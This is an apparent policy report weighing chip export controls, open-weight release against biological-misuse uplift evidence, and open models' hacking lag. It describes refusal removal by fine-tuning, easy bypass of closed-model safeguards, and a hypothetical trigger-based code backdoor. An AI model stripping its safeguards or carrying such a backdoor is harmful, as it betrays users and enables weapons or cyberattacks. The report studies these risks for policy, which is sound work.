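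Epoch AI points out in its analysis that better algorithms help a follower catch up only if they help it more than they help the leader. Leading companies read their rivals' papers too, and they can run more experiments to find new algorithms. Chinese developers themselves have complained about chips. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said in January that the gap with the United States may be widening, according to GovCon Wire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China’s AI Push*. But that was six months before Kimi K3, so his remark is poor evidence about the gap now.

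Chatham House and Epoch AI disagree less than it seems. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and Epoch AI doesn't claim that the controls stop Chinese progress. Controls can delay a country from building advanced AI by several months without preventing it, and whether that counts as failure depends on how valuable the delay is.

Chatham House makes a stronger argument when it says that any single point of control will invite evasion, as the table above shows. But one of the layers it lists, compute thresholds in American or European law, would do little to slow developers in China because it doesn't bind them. The cloud checks and query limits would do more, and the November rule and the safeguards against distillation are versions of these.

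### Whether the race with China settles these choices

People who believe the United States must stay ahead of China still need to know how many chips arrive by each route, what a measure would cost and where Chinese developers would turn next. The answers are the same for people who reject the idea of a race.

People with opposite views about racing can want the same measures. tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down so that safety work can catch up, and they ask how large the gap with China would then be. A Chinese developer that depends on American chips and American models' answers will also slow down if it loses them, which makes an American slowdown less risky. Someone who wants the United States to race ahead would close the same routes to get a longer lead, but would disagree with tilmanr and Schaeffer about how to use the extra months.

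A person's general view of AI does matter in some cases. As with chip sales, someone who expects a plateau may think a month's lead is worth too little to justify even cheap tracking. Someone who hopes for an agreement with Beijing may worry that tighter controls will make one less likely, or may want to keep the controls as something to trade. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* similarly contrasts a transactional approach to China with strict enforcement. The objection that controls could hurt the chances of an agreement is strongest against the remote-access rule, which openly targets Chinese companies. It is much weaker against safeguards against distillation, because an American company can enforce its own terms of service without any government action against China.

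## Publishing model weights and the help they give a biological attacker

American companies can block foreign developers from using their closed models, but once they publish a model's weights, they can't control who uses it. This openness benefits researchers, small companies and people who want to run a model privately. The most serious objection to it is that someone could use a capable open model to make a biological weapon.

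An attacker can already use the internet, closed models and other developers' open models. The risk of a biological attack should therefore stop a release only if the new weights make a successful attack sufficiently more likely than it already is. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI helps people do biology, but nobody has measured how much of that help depends on open weights.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

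The company behind a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen what people ask and what the model answers, and ban suspicious accounts. Once a model is downloaded, only the trained refusals remain, and they are easy to remove. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff removed them from gpt-oss, the open-weight model the company released in August 2025. They added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so an attacker may not have to do this work.

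A developer who publishes weights also loses the chance to correct a mistake. One of the people who ran the largest laboratory trial of AI help in biology wrote about this problem in a post published by METR, a research group that tests AI models. Companies launched four new frontier models during the eight-week trial. The author therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model, and tightening safeguards if a trial's results are worrying. But this only works if a release is at least partly reversible, so for open weights the evidence has to come before the release.

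### Choosing the baseline

Marginal risk depends on what the attacker would otherwise use. Suppose someone with little training has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous project with the internet alone, 6% with a well-guarded closed model and 8% with the best open model already available. A new open model would raise the chance to 9%. (All four figures are invented.)

| Baseline | Chance of success | What the new model appears to add |
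|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 5% | 4 points |
| Guarded closed model | 6% | 3 points |
| Best existing open model | 8% | 1 point |

The developer should use the last row, because the attacker can already download the older model. Comparing the new model with the internet alone would make the effect of publishing it look four times as large as it is.

If no existing open model is nearly as good as the one being published, the risk it adds is measured against closed models, and so depends on how well their safeguards work. Those safeguards worked badly in 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices access to leading closed models for problems relevant to biological weapons, and 89.6% of them gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. When safeguards are this easy to get past, an open model of the same ability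 adds little risk. As companies improve their safeguards, the total risk falls, but publishing the same open model adds more risk.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's team wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss could become after a skilled attacker had worked on it. They imagined someone with expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Then they did what this attacker would do. After removing the model's refusals, they used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as good as possible at biology problems while it had access to a web browser. (They tried the same with hacking, where extra training achieved little.)

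OpenAI ran four of its own tests on the worst-case model and four from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. The tests covered skills such as finding errors in laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. On OpenAI's tests, the model scored one point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one test and lower on the other three. It was about level with o3 on SecureBio's tests. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols.

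OpenAI's gpt-oss generally did better than other open models, but not by much. It beat DeepSeek's R1 by 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests and roughly matched Moonshot's Kimi K2 on questions about unwritten laboratory know-how. Its clearest lead was on one of OpenAI's troubleshooting tests.

Both comparisons supported release. OpenAI rates a model's biological risk as "High" if the model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It had judged o3 below that level, so a model no better than o3 was probably below it too. Attackers could also already download models nearly as good as gpt-oss, so its release seemed to add only a little to what they had.

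The comparison with open rivals probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the team didn't give the rivals the same worst-case training. The comparison with o3 may understate it, because the team used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent an attacker who gets round every safeguard. That assumption was fair in 2025, given what Zhang and colleagues found, but it would make a new open model look safer than it is if closed models now stop most attackers. Wallace and colleagues also accept that better data and tools could have improved gpt-oss's performance. People who have downloaded the weights can keep looking for such improvements for years.

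OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss safer before publishing its weights by roughly halving the amount of text from several biological datasets in its pretraining. This did not clearly work. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

### Many small steps

Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them adding much. In the release example from the start of the report, a catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm and publishing brings 4 units of benefit. Suppose ten developers each have a slightly better model to publish, and each release would add 0.1 percentage points of risk. Each developer subtracts 1 unit of expected harm from 4 units of benefit, calculates a gain of 3, and publishes.

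But the developers have measured risk against existing open models and benefits against having no open model. If people already have last month's model, the next one might add only 0.3 units of benefit. The ten releases then bring 4 + 9 × 0.3 = 6.7 units of benefit and 10 units of expected harm. If the later developers had also measured benefits against existing open models, each would have found a net loss of 0.7 units and not released its model.

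A related mistake is to assume that a rival will publish anyway. If two developers have equally good models and each reasons that the other's release makes its own harmless, both will publish, and neither will account for the risk they create together.

### The baseline since August 2025

Open models have improved a lot in the 16 months since OpenAI's comparison. Kimi K3, for example, is far more capable than the Kimi K2 that OpenAI tested. Nobody seems to have published a like-for-like update for biology, but *LabCompiler* (2026) gives a hint. It describes a system, built around the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, that corrects faulty laboratory protocols. The system consistently beat closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on a set of practical biology questions called LAB-Bench. The closed models mostly lacked the same supporting software, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek's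 model is better at biology. But attackers can also build software around an open model.

The delay between closed and open models gives another rough estimate. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High risk in biology in July 2025. If open models trail closed ones by four to ten months in biology, as they do on many other tests, an open model reached the same level between November 2025 and May 2026.

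So a developer who now publishes a model no better than the best open ones can repeat OpenAI's argument with more confidence. A developer who publishes a model as good as the best closed ones can't, because attackers would get it several months earlier. Whether those months matter depends on how much the models help attackers.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Because the filters were off, the trial is a reasonable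 guide to what a novice could do with an equally capable open model, even though the models tested were closed.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They knew what to produce but had to find out how, and which of the available materials to use. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks that together model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials.

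Four people with AI managed this, compared with five without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial, gives the success rates for the individual tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
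| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But AI users had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference.

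The trial can't rule out that AI helped a fair amount. Before it began, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because they did this analysis after seeing the results, it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it is a better guide than a gap of one person. AI models from mid-2025 probably helped novices a little and almost certainly didn't make most of them competent.

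A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), weakly supports the same conclusion. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common three-day procedure. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who did not. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the study is mostly useful for its observations. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

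### Why tests on a computer show more help

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when novices worked only on computers. Their 57 participants tackled eight sets of biological problems, some for as long as 13 hours. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI, or about three and a half times as high. The headline result describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

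On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1% and experts 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI, so these results don't mean that the novices had become better virologists.

AI failed to help participants on only one of the eight problem sets, a long virology design task (53% with AI and 58% without). The researchers had given participants the scientific paper that described the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it already provided much of the help AI would have given. If so, AI helps most when the difficulty is finding and interpreting information.

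Laboratory work requires skills that written questions don't test, such as recognising healthy cells and keeping samples clean. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may also use models poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI users never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong.

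Novices' clumsiness in following good AI advice only partly explains why AI didn't help them more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before starting laboratory work. The trial had recorded 56 AI users as requesting the correct pieces, but many had also requested several others and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a workable plan. Of those, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the laboratory step was as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

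Much of the failure came from bad advice on a problem a computer could have solved. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. As a rough estimate, if all 60 AI users who asked for materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, the success rate for assembling DNA would have been 32% instead of 16%. If the other core tasks stayed equally hard, the share completing all three would have doubled to about 11%, or 1.6 times the rate in the internet group. This estimate may be too high, because people who chose badly may also have been worse in the laboratory, or too low, because newer models may help with the other tasks too.

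### Whether hands-on skill is much of a barrier

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by experience and find hard to write down. Many sceptics think the need for it prevents amateurs with chatbots from carrying out biological attacks. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They say a beginner can learn to handle liquids and keep work sterile in weeks, even without supervision, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think expert judgement is a real barrier, but that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn each year.

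The Active Site trial supports part of this. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, yet 55% of people with only the internet succeeded. But more than four-fifths of each group failed to produce the harmless virus. Even among the 29 AI users who had a workable plan for assembling DNA, 17 failed. Some of them may have run out of time or received other bad advice, so not every failure shows a lack of manual skill. The trial also understates the difficulty of the whole project, because participants got a working laboratory and its supplies for free and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous effort. But a determined attacker could spend more than 156 hours on it.

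Newer evidence doesn't settle how far AI has weakened this barrier. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tested frontier models on planning DNA work. The models handled many single operations but couldn't reliably combine them into a plan that would work from start to finish. The failed plans looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew the requirements could spot the errors, which is a particular problem for novices. This result also qualifies Rodriguez and colleagues' finding, because a model that no longer makes the mistakes of 2025 can still make others in a longer plan.

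Automation could reduce the need for hands-on skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts once the model had seen and fixed its programming errors. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a Chinese laboratory where AI agents plan and run experiments from ordinary written requests. But people built and stocked that laboratory and dealt with some of its breakdowns, and Turner points out that the work doesn't show a novice could do anything dangerous with it. For now, such laboratories mostly shift the need for skill from the person who wants the experiment to the people who run the equipment, who might notice a suspicious request.

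Before the trial's results were out, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They relied on examples of what the models would explain. Such examples aren't enough, because trial participants using unfiltered models still mostly failed at easier work. The trial doesn't refute the claim for people more capable than its participants.

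### Help to people who already know some biology

Trained biologists may be more important to study than novices. They can ask better questions and notice when an answer is wrong, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that even people with basic university training may gain more than novices do. The same proportional gain also adds more when someone starts with a higher chance of success. If AI multiplies everyone's chance by 1.4, a novice's rises from 5% to 7%, while a biologist's rises from 40% to 56%, which is eight times the novice's gain in percentage points.

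There are far more novices than biologists, and a biologist with a 40% chance of success was already dangerous before AI. Experts may also depend less on open weights, because they can break a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions for a closed model. If so, help to experts would make up a smaller share of the risk from publishing weights than of AI's total biological risk.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that measures how much AI helps experts. According to the METR post, this is difficult partly because experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research itself needs closer oversight. OpenAI's High threshold, as the gpt-oss paper describes it, is also about what a model can do for novices, so both the best trial and the best-documented release decision leave experts out.

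### What the trial did to forecasts

The trial's results surprised both forecasters and experts. Beforehand, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, expecting 8% and 16%, while virologists were furthest off, expecting 30% and 40%.

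The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Only 26 lowered their estimate, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

This changed so little partly because laboratory accidents were already a risk without AI, and because the forecasters were making predictions about a year when models would be better. They expected 7% of AI users to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

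Parry and colleagues then asked what a more worrying result would mean. If a repeat found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of AI users succeeding and still only 5% of the internet group, the median yearly risk of an outbreak would be 0.7%. The risk would be 0.3% if only 5% of AI users succeeded, and 1.3% if half did. The relationship is close to linear, with each additional percentage point of success among AI users adding about 0.02 percentage points to the risk.

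That line doesn't fit well with the forecasters' other answers. In the first survey, they expected 27% of AI users to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%, yet they said that 25% in a later trial would imply 0.7%. Perhaps they cared about the ratio between the groups, which they had originally expected to be a little over two rather than five. They may also have seen a jump from 5% to 25% within a year as a sign that success rates would keep rising sharply. Or people may not be able to predict reliably how a result would change their minds, in which case the slope could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

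### The share due to open release

Even an accurate forecast of outbreak risk wouldn't tell a developer whether to publish. The forecasters estimated the risk from all sources, and attackers can get help from closed models as well as open ones. The risk that one publication adds is roughly

*m* = *a* × *s* × *t*

where *a* is the yearly outbreak risk that AI help of this quality adds, *s* is the share of it that depends on open weights because attackers couldn't get the same help from closed models, and *t* is the number of years until someone else would publish an equally capable model.

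The forecasts give two values for *a*. Compared with 5% of AI users succeeding, the line above adds 0.04 percentage points a year if 7% succeed, as the forecasters expect for 2026, and 0.4 points if 25% succeed. An outbreak that just meets the forecasters' definition costs about $1 trillion, either in damage or in 100,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. The table gives the expected harm from publishing if *s* is 1, meaning that closed models don't help attackers.

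| Success among AI users in a new trial | An equal open model would follow in four months | No equal open model for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $130 million | $1.2 billion |
| 25% | $1.3 billion | $12 billion |

If attackers could get 90% of the help from closed models anyway, all four figures would fall by a factor of ten. A developer would then break even at $13 million in the mildest case, and one who thinks closed models are secure would break even at $12 billion in the worst case. Existing evidence bears on *a* and, through measurements of capability lag, on *t*, but nobody has measured *s*.

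Active Site intends to repeat its trial, which cost $1.9 million, but no repeat seems to have appeared yet. Whether a repeat would be worth that much for a release decision depends heavily on *s*. Suppose publishing four months before a rival brings benefits worth $500 million, and a developer thinks a new trial has a 10% chance of showing 25% success and a 90% chance of showing 7%. If *s* is 1, the expected harm is about $250 million, so the developer would publish without a trial. A trial that gave the true answer would prevent the release in the bad case, so it would be worth about $83 million on average. If *s* is 0.1, even a 25% result implies a harm of only $130 million. The developer would publish whatever the result, so the trial would be worth nothing for this decision.

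These values also depend on the results being ready in time. An eight-week trial that began only after the model was finished would take half of the four months.

A better trial would give one group closed models with their safeguards on, and give a second group the same models plus the best open model with its refusals removed. Both groups would have the internet. The difference between their results would directly measure how much open weights help novices. According to METR, most of a trial's costs are fixed and adding another model is easy. But with success rates near 5%, the researchers would need many more participants or would have to rely on progress through individual steps. Even then, a trial can't show how often a company would catch a real attacker by monitoring what they ask its model.

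### Whether wider views of AI risk matter here

If most of the existential risk from AI comes from losing control of closed frontier systems, publishing a model's weights changes that risk little, so someone's estimate of the risk should have little effect on their decision about publication. Someone who fears that people will deliberately remove an open model's restraints and set it loose has a separate reason to oppose publication, and biological trials can't test whether that fear is justified.

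The estimate of outbreak risk matters more, because AI help may multiply the existing danger instead of adding a fixed amount. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. If a fivefold uplift raises everyone's estimate in the same proportion as the median, from 0.3% to 0.7%, it adds about 0.007 percentage points at the low figure and 1.3 points at the high one. At $1 trillion an outbreak, the expected added harm is $67 million a year at the low figure and $13 billion at the high one. Respondents' estimates were much closer together after they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so at least some of the disagreement may be resolvable.

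## Restricting open models that other countries publish

A government can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model's weights, but it can restrict what domestic companies do with them. In July 2026, days after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Criminals and foreign states could still download the weights after a ban on foreign open models. Misuse is the usual objection to open models, but the case for a ban has to rest on other dangers, such as hidden flaws or dependence on China. For misuse, the more useful question is how long defenders have before an open model can do what the best closed models already do. Researchers have measured this delay best for hacking.

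### The July debate

In 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have blocked Americans from using their technology without a licence, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). By July 2026 officials were also considering security warnings and limits on government purchases. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then wrote that the government had evidence of Moonshot distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

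On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies signed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, and Google and OpenAI joined them that weekend. More than 50 companies backed the letter, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026). The signers argued that open models widen access to advanced AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control, that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Constantin's *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (2026) reports that a group of nearly 200 startups warned that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic.

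Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and David Sacks accused it of lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a July 27 post for the company that it had never advocated a ban. He argued that banning use by American businesses would not address misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He was more worried that an authoritarian government could have a more powerful model than any American one and keep it secret. He wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claims about safeguards and defenders, and wanted tests to settle such questions.

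Beijing warned that it would answer any penalties with its own. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put the developers on the Entity List, and describes a mix of procurement bans, technical barriers to distillation and support for American open models. In November officials were discussing a milder measure that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

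### Whom a ban would stop

Let *D* be the yearly harm from misuse of Chinese open models, *f* the fraction of that harm a ban would prevent, and *C* the ban's yearly cost. If misuse is the only concern, the ban is worthwhile when

*f* × *D* > *C*

If *f* is zero, *D* makes no difference, and everyone should reject the ban, however great they think the danger is. If *f* is 1% and the ban costs American companies $5 billion a year (an invented figure), misuse would have to do more than $500 billion of harm a year for the ban to be worthwhile.

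The fraction probably isn't quite zero, because some attackers rent a hosted copy of a model and some hosts are American. But those attackers could easily go elsewhere. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking when its weights came out in August, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 160 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H200 chips.

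Requiring American hosts to screen requests would be a better way to stop these attackers, because it would not restrict Airbnb. Attackers face little screening at present. In an experiment for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*) used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser, and no provider refused their requests.

Export controls have the same weakness once weights are public. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could obey this crude order because it ran the service. Nobody can switch off downloaded weights, so Khawam argues that export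 controls have to act earlier.

### Flaws, dependence and competition

A stronger argument for a ban is that Chinese models might contain hidden flaws. A company that runs the weights on its own servers doesn't have to send data to the developer, but it still relies on the model's output. A developer could, for example, train a model to write sound code for most customers but leave a security hole whenever a request mentions a certain military contractor. Testers who don't know the trigger could easily miss the hole.

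This argument justifies a ban only if the expected loss from such a flaw exceeds what companies save by using the models. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that a leading Chinese open model contains a deliberate backdoor, but this is weak reassurance because backdoors are so hard to find. Suppose a company saves $5 million a year with a Chinese model, and a hidden flaw would cost it $50 million. It should stop using the model if it thinks the yearly chance of that loss is above 10%. An electricity grid operator with the same savings and $10 billion at stake should stop if the chance is above 0.05%. Someone who thinks the chance is about 1% should therefore want Chinese models kept out of the grid but not out of Airbnb's customer service. Procurement bans and rules for critical infrastructure fit this reasoning much better than a general ban.

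Dependence on foreign suppliers is less of a concern with open models than with chips. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, points out that providers can't change or withdraw an open model that someone already runs. If Beijing stopped its developers from publishing models, American users could keep running the ones they had, though these would slowly fall behind. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was nearly three months further behind the leaders than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December, so a user who switched to Ergo would lose about that much progress and have to adapt their software. A ban would impose that loss now to avoid possibly suffering it later. That makes sense only if switching will become much harder, for instance because cheap Chinese models drive American open developers out of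 business.

Whether a ban would help American competition depends on where customers went next. Many would have to pay a lot more for a closed model. For security tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus and $0.28 for DeepSeek. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes Sacks's worry that rules made in the name of safety could entrench the largest companies. Amodei accepts that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he says this was never his goal. If the aim is to build up American open developers, the government could fund them directly without raising everyone else's costs.

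Sanctions could also punish distillation, but they would deter it only if Chinese developers valued American customers more than the months of work that distillation saves them. That seems doubtful for a company like Moonshot, which gives its weights away and turned to Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access to theirs.

The disclosure plan would do little about any of these dangers, but it is cheap and would show officials how many companies rely on Chinese models, and in which industries, before they decide whether dependence is a problem.

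### How far behind open models are at hacking

AISI estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It matched each open model to the earlier closed model with the closest test results and counted the months between their releases. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography, and their difficulty ranged from suitable for a technically minded novice to requiring an expert with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. The other set had models attack simulated company networks, and included the 32-step attack that Kimi K3 later finished once in ten tries.

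Epoch AI published a different estimate in October. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on this version, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The American institute CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 provides a third comparison.

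| Estimate | Open model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
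| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI measured the gap back from October, when it did the analysis, while AISI measured it from the open model's release. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was roughly four to six months behind, much like its predecessor, so the last row doesn't show that the gap widened over the summer.

Counting from release to release is also more useful for defenders, because their head start ends when the weights are published. In the clearest example, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing. Five months later, in September, Anthropic said in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that similarly capable models had arrived.

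That was slightly early. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index, five points above GLM-5.3. The best closed score rose from 157 in March to 171 in October, or about two points a month. If open models improve at that pace, one would match Mythos Preview around mid-November, about seven months after the defenders got it.

GLM-5.3 is also much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5, but 54.4% on a test of building attacks, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a separate six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. This helps defenders a little, since they need to find and fix flaws but attackers need to exploit them.

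All of these lags could shrink suddenly. AISI didn't try to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its simulated networks also had no staff defending them, so the results are a poor guide to attacks on well-defended companies, whether the attacker uses an open or a closed model.

### What defenders can do with the time

Defenders can use a head start to find and fix existing flaws. The Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had comparable models. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's users install the fix, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw is.

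Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before it ships them to users. Ament and colleagues tested how quickly an attacker with an open model could exploit this delay. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, once in only 12 hours, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An attacker would have had to prepare first, since the project cost over $100,000 in total. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

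Firefox now ships updates every week. Suppose its developers publish fixes at an even rate through the week before each release. If an attacker needs two days to turn a fix into an attack, users are exposed for an average of 1.8 days per fix. If the attacker needs 12 hours, they are exposed for an average of 3 days. With daily releases, an attacker who needs two days would always be too late, and one who needs 12 hours would have an average of three hours per fix.

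Most organisations are much slower than Mozilla. As Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains, they often have to check that a fix won't cause crashes and schedule downtime to install it, and most attacks already use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched. Attackers have sped up. Digital Today cites two cases from Google's M-Trends 2026 report in which hackers exploited a newly disclosed flaw, one within 20 hours and the other within 10. A hospital that takes 30 days to install a fix would be exposed for about four weeks, whether the attack took 12 hours or two days to build.

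A lead of several months helps defenders remove old flaws, but it doesn't solve the problem of slow patching. Once open models can turn fixes into attacks, every new fix starts a race of hours or days between attackers and the people installing it. Each extra month of lead delays this problem by a month. That helps an organisation a lot if it could use the time to change how it installs updates, but otherwise the organisation gains only a month of safety.

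### Who gains from wide access

The strongest argument that wide access favours defenders is that a software maker can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and one fix can protect every user. Small teams and volunteers who maintain widely used software can't always get access to restricted models such as Mythos, an argument Zhipu made for GLM-5.3, as Baptista and Chen reported. Zhipu published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects when it announced the model. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible later stage in which organisations use AI agents to find and patch flaws in the software they run, without waiting for the vendor. If that works, the hospital's 30 days could shrink to one.

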